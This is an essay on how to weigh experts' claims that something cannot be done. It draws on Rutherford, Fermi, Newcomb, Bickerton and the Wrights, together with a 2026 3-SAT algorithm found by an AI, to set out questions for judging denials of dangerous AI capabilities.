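# Why experts fail to foresee workable mechanisms, and how to weigh their denials of dangerous AI capabilities

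## What it means to say that something cannot be done

A denial is an expert's statement that nobody can do a certain thing, either at all or within a stated time. Governments, companies and ordinary people constantly rely on denials because they cannot prepare for every danger, and an expert's word is usually the easiest reason to set one aside. The most consequential denials about artificial intelligence concern dangerous capabilities, which are things an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen.

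Expert claims that something cannot be done have a mixed record. Prominent scientists and engineers dismissed the domestic electric light, the aeroplane and the Moon rocket, in some cases only a few years before other people built them. Physicists have also dismissed perpetual motion machines for well over a century, and nobody has built one. To judge how far to trust a particular denial, a reader therefore has to start with what it claims.

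A mechanism is one way of producing an effect. A propeller-driven wing and a hot-air balloon are both mechanisms for flight, and a neutron chain reaction is a mechanism for releasing nuclear energy. Experts mostly know about mechanisms, but the questions they get from the public are mostly about effects. When an expert shows that a mechanism fails, this shows only that the effect will not come about in that way, but the audience often concludes that it cannot come about at all.

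### Four different denials

"It can't be done" has at least four meanings, and speakers slide from one to another, sometimes within a single sentence.

The strongest claim that something cannot be done is that a law of nature forbids it. In 1926, thirty-three years before a Soviet rocket put half a ton on the Moon, a professor named A. W. Bickerton made this claim about sending a projectile there. *The Failure of Nerve* (1962), a chapter from science writer Arthur C. Clarke's book on prediction, records the argument. To escape the Earth, a gram of matter must travel at 7 miles a second, which Bickerton calculated would take 15,180 calories. A gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, yields less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself and that the proposal was "basically impossible". His arithmetic was fine, but he had assumed, without saying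 so, that the fuel must make the journey too. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth and passes the energy to a small payload, so on Bickerton's own figures ten pounds of nitroglycerine could send up one pound of cargo, before allowing for tanks and engines.

Someone could refute a denial of this kind by showing that the law is false, which is rare, or that the law does not rule out the arrangement in question. Bickerton's denial was refuted in the second way, which left the law of conservation of energy intact.

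A more modest denial is that no known method does the thing. The astronomer Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane covered only known substances, machinery and forces. Such a denial can be true when the expert makes it, but one working method is enough to refute it later. Until then, its weight depends on how hard people have looked, and sometimes they have hardly looked at all. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord complains of people who call it "probably impossible" for the United States and China to verify an agreement on AI after giving the question less than eight hours' thought. He contrasts this with the Cold War, when each superpower wanted proof that the other had scrapped its bombers. Eventually somebody proposed sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the halves on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord argues that people find such solutions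 after spending a long time on a problem, though he grants that years of thought about AI might turn up nothing.

Sometimes an expert who says that something cannot be done means that it would cost too much. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering conceded that a machine might carry one or two passengers across the Atlantic, but only at a price that a capitalist who owned a yacht could pay. A denial like this is refuted if the price falls or if a buyer appears who will pay the old price. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than nine-tenths fuel, which left almost nothing for the payload, and he let his listeners conclude that nobody would bother to build one. His calculations still held that summer, but by then the United States had an atomic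 bomb, which made it worth building a very large rocket to carry a small payload.

Last, an expert may mean only that the thing will not happen soon. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was impossible "for many years". We can test such a claim only by waiting, and only if the expert names a date. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile twelve years later, in 1957, but people can disagree about whether that counts as "many years". Bush also slid from one claim to another. He said that nobody in the world knew how to build such a weapon, which was reasonable, then that nobody would build one for a very long time, and then advised the senators to "leave that out of our thinking". The advice looks worst in hindsight, because Clarke writes that the Pentagon virtually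 abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade.

These denials differ in strength. If a law of nature really forbids something, no method will achieve it, at any price or by any date. But the weaker denials don't imply the stronger ones. Something may be years away even though several people know how to do it, or ruinously expensive even though no law of nature forbids it.

### Why "it can" and "it cannot" are unequal claims

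One working method is enough to show that something can be done, even if many others fail and nobody understands why that one works. Showing that it cannot be done requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has listed. An expert who has tried twenty approaches and watched all of them fail has good evidence about those twenty. To conclude that it cannot be done, the expert also needs to establish either that there are no other approaches or that some general argument rules out the rest.

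Some denials deserve nearly complete trust because they rest on a general argument that covers even mechanisms nobody has thought of. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines that no inventor has yet drawn. An expert without such an argument could be wrong because of what the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls an unconceived alternative, a possibility that is consistent with present knowledge but has not yet occurred to anyone.

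Computer science supplied a very clear example in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps, which quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with $n$ in the worst case, and for some twenty-five years researchers used it as a premise in showing that other problems were hard. OpenAI announced a counterexample on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day; its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$ itself. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language in which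 a computer checks each step of a proof. Because the hypothesis was a claim about every possible algorithm, one algorithm was enough to refute it. The earlier failures to find one had covered only the approaches that people had tried.

In the same episode, Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* used OpenAI's own parameters to work out how large a problem must be before the new method does more than exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version that achieves the paper's best bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem of either size. So the claim that no fast method exists in principle is false, but this particular algorithm does not contradict someone who said "you will not solve large, hard cases of this on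 a real machine". Anyone who treats the two claims as one will either overestimate the algorithm's practical effect or wrongly dismiss the theoretical result.

### Clarke's two failures and his first law

Clarke sorted mistaken denials into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the expert does not admit that it might exist.

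His gravest example of failed nerve is the long-range rocket. Once the weight of the atomic bomb was known to be five tons, anybody could calculate that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. American and Soviet planners faced the same figure. The Soviets built the 200-ton rocket, and the Americans held back until lighter bombs made a smaller one sufficient. (One could call that thrift, since the lighter bombs did arrive. The price was second place in the race to space.)

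Clarke's companion chapter, *The Failure of Imagination*, uses the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example. In 1835 Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical make-up. The spectroscope, which splits light into its colours and so reveals the elements that emitted or absorbed it, proved him wrong. Clarke does not blame Comte, because he thinks no one could have imagined the instrument. He also invents a physicist of about 1890 who is told that two lumps of uranium, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The physicist considers chemical reactions, batteries, coiled springs, compressed gas and spinning flywheels, and correctly rules out each as the source. His conclusion is still false, because his list leaves out the energy of the atomic nucleus.

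The two failures call for different checks. An outsider may catch a failure of nerve by reading what is already in print. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for every pound of payload. The right figure was nearer one ton, and Robert Goddard's paper on rockets, long available from the Smithsonian Institution, could have corrected him. Comte, by contrast, could not have learned of the spectroscope by reading.

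But "nerve" doesn't describe Campbell's mistake well. By Clarke's own account, Campbell assumed a wasteful route and too gentle an acceleration, then did the mathematics flawlessly. A bold person could just as easily have made the same assumptions. Clarke's classes are more useful for asking whether somebody already knew the missing piece than for judging an expert's character.

Clarke drew what people now call his first law from these cases. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right; when he says that it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Clarke added, partly in jest, that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. A claim of possibility is easier to support than a claim of impossibility, because a scientist who calls a thing possible often has a method in mind, and one method is enough to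 make the claim true.

No count supports Clarke's law as a literal statement about how often scientists are right, and both halves have drawn objections. *When You Shouldn't Listen to a Distinguished but Elderly Scientist* (2018) questions the first half, that such a scientist is right when he calls something possible. It responded to the announcement by Michael Atiyah, a very eminent mathematician then in his late eighties, that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His colleagues were sceptical, and his eminence was no guarantee that the proof worked. Isaac Asimov gave the best-known reply to the second half, that such a scientist is probably wrong when he calls something impossible. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* records his corollary of February 1977, that when the lay public rallies with great fervour to an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are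 probably right after all. Asimov was writing about pseudoscience. Clarke himself accepted that perpetual motion was impossible and called it a wild dream.

Clarke also overreached when he wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. He accepted denials based on laws of nature but dismissed the others, as though people could overcome any limit of cost or time with enough desire.

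### How the old cases entered the argument about AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for an unmistakable sign before preparing for AI as capable as people across the board. He pointed to Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi on nuclear energy and Wilbur Wright on flight, who all doubted something that arrived within a few years or thought it was far off. He argued that people often say something is "decades away" because they don't see how to do it, and that this feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.

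In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, answered his colleagues' denials separately. He responded to a report's claim that superhuman robots were probably not even possible by asking what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Others thought such machines were possible but too far off to worry about, and he replied that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing.

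Ord used the nuclear and aviation cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. He concluded, more narrowly than Clarke, that eminent scientists' confident dismissals of a technology are a reason to doubt it, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it".

One objection is that experts are usually right and the famous errors are hand-picked. Alexander, in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whom the establishment had supposedly ridiculed before they were proved right. He accepted two outright and counted two more as half. Most of the others had met only brief doubt, or had respected colleagues on their side throughout. His check concerns the reception of new theories more than predictions about technology, but it does show that such stories become exaggerated when retold. Aird, in *Failures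 in technology forecasting* (2020), made the objection directly against Ord and Yudkowsky. They and Russell draw on the same few cases, some of which are less clear than the short versions suggest, and anyone who looks for mistaken forecasts will find some, however rare they are. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on Aird's post, answered that even hand-picked cases are evidence if the pool is small. If there have been only about a hundred technologies of the greatest importance, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised nearly everyone, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2 per cent.

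The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ord's argument requires only that confident denials are sometimes wrong when the stakes are enormous, and Aird says he strongly agrees with that. Clarke's "very probably wrong" requires evidence of how often denials are wrong, which a collection of anecdotes cannot provide.

### A denial about AI

Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers at a conference to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. Programs then scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and the panellist felt quite confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 per cent within two years, "regardless of the techniques people use". This is a good denial because it gives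 a threshold and a date, and explicitly covers every method, known or unknown.

A denial of the same form, "No AI system will be able to do X within three years," is on its face about timing. Only a system that does X within that time refutes it, so one that does X a month later leaves it standing. The words "able to" also make it a claim about what AI could do, rather than what it will do. Ord lists confusing the two among the common mistakes in forecasting AI. A developer may have a system that can do X and never let anyone use it for that.

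An expert who says that AI will not be able to do X within three years has not said why, and she could have any of several reasons. If X is reading a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and never reused, she can cite a proof that covers every possible program, so the three-year limit is irrelevant. If X is already possible but costs a hundred million dollars each time, we should watch the price and anyone who can already afford it. If she says that no present system does X and that she cannot see how one would, her forecast is based only on the methods she knows.

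## Establishing exactly what the expert denied

Before asking why an expert denies that AI will do something, a listener needs to know what event she ruled out, what period she had in mind, whom she was addressing and how sure she was. People who repeat a denial tend to drop these details. Writers on AI keep quoting remarks by Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, all of which look different in their original wording.

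### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, opened a discussion at the Leicester meeting of the British Association, where scientists presented their work to the press and public. According to Ord, Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and the next morning the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard discovered the chain reaction.

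Reports of Rutherford's speech differ. In the journal *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) reports his warning to people who looked for power in transmutations (changing one element into another by firing particles at atomic nuclei) that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, gives a fuller sentence, in which the moonshine is the claim that we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers dropped the qualification almost at once. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable report printed in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times two days after the speech, said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

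Rutherford was right with the qualification included. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, which is a lot for one atom, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If every proton carries a million electron volts, each split takes $10^8 \times 10^6 = 10^{14}$ electron volts and releases $1.7 \times 10^7$, so the process consumes about six million times as much energy as it releases.

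Rutherford also made a much broader claim. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) quotes a 1939 biography in which he says of commercially useful atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able" to control it. This denial has no time limit and was false. "Not likely" leaves some chance, but there is no record that anyone asked him how much. These wordings all concern power, industry and commerce, and none mentions a weapon, so a reader who took "moonshine" to mean that there would be no atomic bomb was applying it to a different question.

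Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may have been deliberately obscuring what he saw as a potential weapon. The history by Badash and colleagues offers a little support for this. Around 1930 Rutherford suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if somebody could produce them cheaply in quantity. But he had been discouraging talk of atomic power since at least 1914, and he told an old friend in private that if atoms could disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". The simplest reading is that he sincerely thought particle accelerators would never yield useful power and was less sure about neutrons.

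### The idea that the remark provoked

Szilard read about the speech in the London newspapers. In the version he remembered, anyone who talked of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale was talking moonshine, with no qualification. He was still thinking about this when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. Szilard recalls that as he crossed, it occurred to him that some element might split when it absorbed one neutron and give off two. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a chain reaction.

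James Chadwick had identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Nuclei repel protons, because both carry positive charge, but they do not repel neutrons. More importantly, Cockcroft and Walton had to supply the energy for every projectile, whereas in Szilard's scheme the experimenter supplies only the first few neutrons, and each split releases the neutrons that cause the next ones.

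Ord's phrase "very next morning" is hard to support, and his footnote acknowledges some debate over the timing. Szilard gives no exact date, and another of his accounts, *England 1933*, places the walk only in the autumn. Badash and colleagues place a visit to Rutherford's laboratory before the walk. Szilard proposed a chain reaction using protons and alpha particles, which exasperated Rutherford, who knew how rarely such particles hit anything. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

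Szilard's answer was also incomplete, because he didn't know which element would work. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described the chain reaction and the critical mass it would need. His favourite candidate was beryllium, but an error in the published mass of helium had misled him. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for a search through all the elements. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

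That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process physicists soon named fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to cancel his letter. He had believed in the chain reaction for five years and gave up just as Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction he needed. If he had announced publicly that he was giving up, people would probably quote him today alongside Rutherford.

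### Fermi's "remote possibility"

After the discovery of fission, physicists knew to check whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep any such result from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons.

Around 1 February 1939, Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission emitted neutrons, in which case, of course, somebody could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

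As Szilard worded it, Fermi's ten per cent applied to the emission of neutrons, and the chain reaction would follow almost automatically. Fermi gave no date and no odds for a bomb. "Nuts!" may not have been a forecast, since Badash and colleagues treat it as his reply to the proposal for secrecy, which went against the tradition of open science. Our knowledge of the exchange also depends on Szilard's memory, which he recorded on tape some twenty years later.

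According to Szilard, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking every precaution. They could have agreed on ten per cent and still disagreed about this. A listener who hears an expert play something down therefore can't tell, from the tone alone, whether the expert thinks it improbable or thinks that scientists should avoid alarming people. (Which precautions to take is a further question.)

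An experiment showed within about a month that fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it with a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons, aimed these at uranium and looked for fast neutrons, which had to come from fission. They saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi, despite his estimate of ten per cent, had independently set up an experiment to look for them too.

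Later retellings shorten this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, follows Rabi's retort with "Fermi reconsidered." Szilard does not record Fermi changing his mind that day, and Badash and colleagues date Fermi's reassessment to March, after the measurements.

Physicists then argued about what they could build. In April Niels Bohr said that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", which was a denial about the resources required. In Britain G. P. Thomson gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut off the first man-made nuclear chain reaction.

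### Was ten per cent too low?

Fermi's figure was a mistake only if he had grounds for a higher one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, argued that he did, because nothing in known physics made a chain reaction improbable and the natural projection was therefore that it would work. Yudkowsky suspected Fermi of just putting on a show of sober doubt. Szilard also had a physical argument for a higher figure. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus had too many neutrons for their charge, so he expected them to emit some.

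Some of Yudkowsky's commenters replied that the fragments could also lose their surplus neutrons through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton inside the nucleus instead of being emitted. When Fermi gave his figure, nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission.

Nor does the emission of neutrons guarantee a chain reaction. That depends on the multiplication factor $k$, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If a fission releases $\nu$ neutrons on average and each has a probability $p$ of causing a further fission, then

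$$k = \nu p.$$

The reaction dies out when $k$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, $k = 0.9$ leaves about 5 after fifty generations, while $k = 1.1$ gives about 117,000. For uranium $\nu$ is about 2.5, so more than 40 per cent of the neutrons must cause another fission for the reaction to grow. The others escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split.

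Natural uranium makes this difficult. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which splits only when a fast neutron hits it. Most neutrons slow down before that happens, and uranium-238 then tends to absorb them without splitting. The remaining 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. Fermi's reactor therefore used graphite to slow the neutrons and very pure materials to avoid wasting them, but $k$ was still only just above 1.

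Uranium-235 survives on Earth because its half-life is about 700 million years. The commenters pointed out that no other isotope able to sustain a chain reaction is naturally abundant, and that the next longest-lived, neptunium-237, has a half-life of only about two million years. Plutonium, the other material for bombs, came from reactors that needed uranium-235. If uranium-235 had decayed somewhat faster, Hahn could still have discovered fission, but nobody could have built a bomb in the 1940s. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a follow-up post, Yudkowsky accepted that Fermi's ten per cent may have been justifiable after all, though he couldn't see why it should be ten rather than two or fifty.

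But the scarcity of uranium-235 is a weak defence of what Fermi said that day, because he could not yet have known that it made a chain reaction very nearly impracticable. Bohr proposed only later that month that slow neutrons were splitting the rare isotope, and experimenters took another year to confirm it. A better defence is that nobody had looked for the neutrons. Given Szilard's argument, ten per cent still seems somewhat low, but a single outcome cannot show that it was wrong, since about one in ten events with a ten per cent chance should happen.

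### Wright's fifty years

Ord and Yudkowsky both report that two years before Wilbur Wright achieved flight, he thought it was fifty years away. The story comes from a speech Wright gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. He said that ten years earlier hardly anyone had still hoped for flight, and confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years.

So the evidence is a speech in which Wright, by then a famous inventor, recalled a remark he had made seven years earlier. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird offers three explanations besides a sincere forecast that failed. Wright may have invented the story to make the achievement more impressive, he may have come to remember the remark in a way that made a better story, or he may have said the words in frustration without meaning them as a prediction. One commenter objected that Aird had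 no evidence for any of these, which is true. But even if Wright quoted himself accurately, he made the remark to one person, who went on building aircraft with him, and nobody else could have relied on it.

The remark supports Yudkowsky's point that a problem can feel hopeless to the person about to solve it, but it gives little evidence about how far to trust an expert who tells the public that something is fifty years away.

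### Aird's objections and the replies

Aird objected to each of the nuclear cases separately, in addition to his general complaint about how writers select such cases. He argued that Rutherford's failure was less surprising than it looks, because Rutherford's own remark led Szilard to the idea that refuted it. A commenter replied that this makes things worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen such an effect. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly provoke discoveries, the greatest dangers will come from wherever experts are most dismissive. Aird conceded that he might be wrong about this.

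Both sides probably overstate the connection. Badash and colleagues report that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea by 1934, and that John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since 1932–35. Hahn and Strassmann found fission while trying to identify the products of a neutron experiment, and they could not have read Szilard's secret patent. Rutherford's remark gave Szilard an idea, but others would have developed nuclear energy without it, so Rutherford's broader denial would have proved wrong anyway.

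Aird suggested that Fermi's forecast may have been reasonable and only its wording bad. "Remote possibility" sounds like far less than ten per cent, and if Fermi meant ten, this may have been the one time in ten. The best reply in the comments was that the distinction between a bad forecast and bad wording makes almost no difference to the listener. If experts who privately think there is a ten per cent chance of a catastrophe all call it "remote", the public cannot learn from them whether it is close. Someone who takes "remote" to mean one in a thousand underestimates Fermi's own figure a hundredfold.

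Aird answered that it is still worth knowing which kind of failure occurred, because each kind needs a different remedy. Asking for a number largely fixes bad wording, as Rabi showed with a single question, but it doesn't correct a bad estimate and may even make matters worse by giving people a precise but wrong figure to rely on.

Aird also thought the nuclear case was a poor guide to AI because governments hid their bomb projects, whereas AI research in 2020 was fairly open. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had already begun to close, and that what matters is how open the field is when the decisive advances come. Later events support Kokotajlo's view. The Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026 was internal, so an outside expert who relied on public systems would have been assessing the wrong models.

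Aird also suspected that more people had expected nuclear weapons than the usual story allows, and the record of 1939 supports him. Badash and colleagues found that newspapers discussed uranium explosives that spring, and that physicists at a meeting in Washington publicly debated whether an experiment might blow up miles of the landscape. American scientists did not manage to keep their results secret until mid-1940. A close reader of newspapers in 1939 therefore had better warning than someone who started reading them in 1943.

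Another commenter complained that anyone who wants to excuse a failed prediction can find a reason, and doubted that these cases were any worse than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. The worry is fair because, although Aird's reasons are mostly sensible individually, a critic who applied such reasons only to failures could excuse nearly every expert who was ever wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by settling what a denial means before anyone knows whether it will prove correct.

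### What to ask about a denial today

One commenter quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the danger is far off, but it doesn't specify which danger or how far off it is. The commenter doubts that such experts, if pressed, would put the probability anywhere near ten per cent, but the quote isn't enough to tell whether that's right.

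The first question is what event would prove the expert wrong. For AI, the answer should specify the capability, how reliably the system must show it, how much human help it may have, and whether a laboratory demonstration counts. In 1939 the emission of neutrons, a chain reaction, a power station and a bomb were separate events, and Thomson gave very different odds for the power station and the bomb.

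The next step is to ask what period the denial covers. If the expert won't name a date, it helps to ask how likely she thinks the capability is within two years and within ten. An expert who says one per cent for two years and forty per cent for ten is making a claim about timing, even if her denial sounded absolute at first.

Many experts dislike giving probabilities, but most can compare. Is it more likely than one in ten? More likely than one in a hundred? A few such questions will usually produce a range, which is often more honest than a single figure. If the claim has several steps, each needs its own number. Fermi's had two:

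$$P(\text{chain reaction}) = P(\text{neutrons}) \times P(\text{chain reaction} \mid \text{neutrons}).$$

His "of course" implied that the second factor was close to 1, so the product was about ten per cent. If he had given the second step only an even chance, the product would have been about five per cent.

What an expert denies can also depend on the audience. Rutherford told the public that atomic power was moonshine, but told a defence official that the same research might be important. It helps to ask an expert whether she would say the same to a colleague in private, whether she is trying to prevent a panic, and which systems she has seen.

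After such questions, a remark like Ng's might become "less than a one per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system will kill a thousand people without anyone intending it". (These figures are invented, and Ng might reject all of them.) Other people could then dispute the claim or check whether it came true. If the expert can't be asked, a reader can write down the narrowest and broadest claims the words allow and see whether a decision depends on the difference. In Rutherford's case it does, because the narrow claim was true in 1933 but did not rule out what happened after 1938.

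## Finding the assumption that carries the denial

Once a listener knows exactly what an expert denies, the next step is to find the assumption that the denial depends on. Often the expert neither stated nor examined it. Denials that came with a calculation are the easiest to practise on, because the expert had to write down most of the steps and a reader can check them one at a time. Scientists published several such calculations against aeroplanes and rockets. Most of the arithmetic was right, but the calculations relied on a faulty assumption, and usually somebody had already published what was needed to correct it.

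### Newcomb's flying machine

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his day, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine. He asked readers to picture two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The large machine weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with the cube of size, but it has only four times the wing surface, which grows with the square. Each square foot of its wing must therefore carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

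The geometry is right, and designers still have to work with it. What this argument leaves out is speed. The lift $L$ on a wing depends on its area $A$ and on the square of its speed $v$:

$$L \propto A v^2.$$

If a builder enlarges a flying machine $s$ times, its weight grows as $s^3$ but its wing area only as $s^2$. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the larger machine must fly $\sqrt{s}$ times as fast to stay up. If a flyer one inch across that stays up at two miles an hour were enlarged 400 times, it would be 33 feet across and need to fly at forty miles an hour. Its engine would also have to deliver twenty times as much power for each pound of weight. Size is therefore a real handicap, but whether anyone can build such an engine depends on how much power engines can produce for their weight, which can't be worked out from geometry.

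In a second essay on the subject, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb explained that a flat plane ten feet square would bear a man at a few hundred feet a second. The essay first appeared on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In it he also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's objection that a builder can escape the scaling law by changing the design, so that the machine is in effect many small ones joined together. Newcomb replied that he had meant the law only for two machines "on the same model throughout". After these two concessions, the law rules out only the endless enlargement of one design. Yet he ended by calling his case against the flying machine as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

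Newcomb's conclusion must have rested on something else, which may have been his worry about stopping. He argued that speed alone holds the pilot up, so when the pilot slows down he falls "a dead mass". But an aeroplane whose engine stops is a glider, and gliders had already landed safely. Otto Lilienthal made some two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s and landed on his feet, though a fall killed him in 1896. Chanute, in *Chanute Experiments*, recalls testing models with bricks as passengers, and finding the courage to try full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown that it was feasible. A larger wing also lets an aeroplane fly more slowly. The Wrights' 1903 machine had about 510 square feet of wing against the 100 in Newcomb's example, which by itself cuts the speed needed for a given weight by more than half.

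The engine is a better candidate, but there too the facts were available. In 1896 the astronomer Samuel Langley had flown a steam-driven model weighing about thirty pounds for more than half a mile. The Library of America (2013) reprints the article in which he announced that he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight". He wrote it for McClure's, the magazine that later printed Newcomb's prediction about the watchmaker and the insect. For his full-sized machine, whose failure prompted Newcomb's second essay, Langley had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed some 200 pounds. The Wrights managed with about twelve horsepower. (Newcomb's law was a good guide to Langley's own trouble. The big machine was roughly an enlarged copy of the model, and its frame was probably too weak.)

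Newcomb's denial depended on a rule about history, which he stated near the end. People almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors, he wrote, except by discovering "some agency of which they have had no conception". This may be a good rule. George Cayley had worked out the fixed wing with separate propulsion by 1809, but had no engine light enough to drive it. The petrol engine was the new agency, and by 1903 it was already powering cars. Newcomb was waiting for a metal a hundred times as strong as steel, or for control over gravity, and did not check whether something more ordinary was already available.

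The Wrights' first flights did not contradict his exact words, since he had denied only that men could fly "long distances". Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* compared his sentence with a flight long enough to contradict it, which Harry Atwood made in stages in August 1911.

### Kelvin's letter

Some denials contain no argument to check. In December 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who was trying to rescue the failing Aeronautical Society, invited Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist, to join it. Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing good from any of the trials he had heard of (Pritchard, *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow (1860-1937)*).

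He added that Baden-Powell's kites had greatly interested him. This is odd, because he knew from them that a cloth surface of practical size could hold up a man. In January 1894 Baden-Powell had raised a man with a kite of some 500 square feet, nearly the area of the Wrights' later wings. A kite held in a wind gets the same lift as a wing that moves through still air at the same speed and angle. The remaining problems were to replace the string with an engine and to find a way of steering. Kelvin may have had reasons for thinking this hopeless, but he gave none.

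Kelvin's letter was a private refusal to join a society that had 39 members the following March, not advice to the public. Writers who quote it beside Newcomb's essays make it look more considered than it was. The letter gives his opinion without an argument, and a listener who receives a denial of this kind has to ask for the argument before assessing it.

### Bickerton's projectile

A. W. Bickerton did give an argument, and it is the cleanest case of all because both his numbers are sound: 15,180 calories for a gram that leaves the Earth at 7 miles a second, and less than 1,500 in a gram of nitroglycerine. Seven miles is 11,265 metres, so the energy of motion per kilogram is

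$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(11{,}265)^2 \approx 6.3 \times 10^7 \text{ joules},$$

or about 15,200 calories a gram. Modern tables put nitroglycerine at about 1,500.

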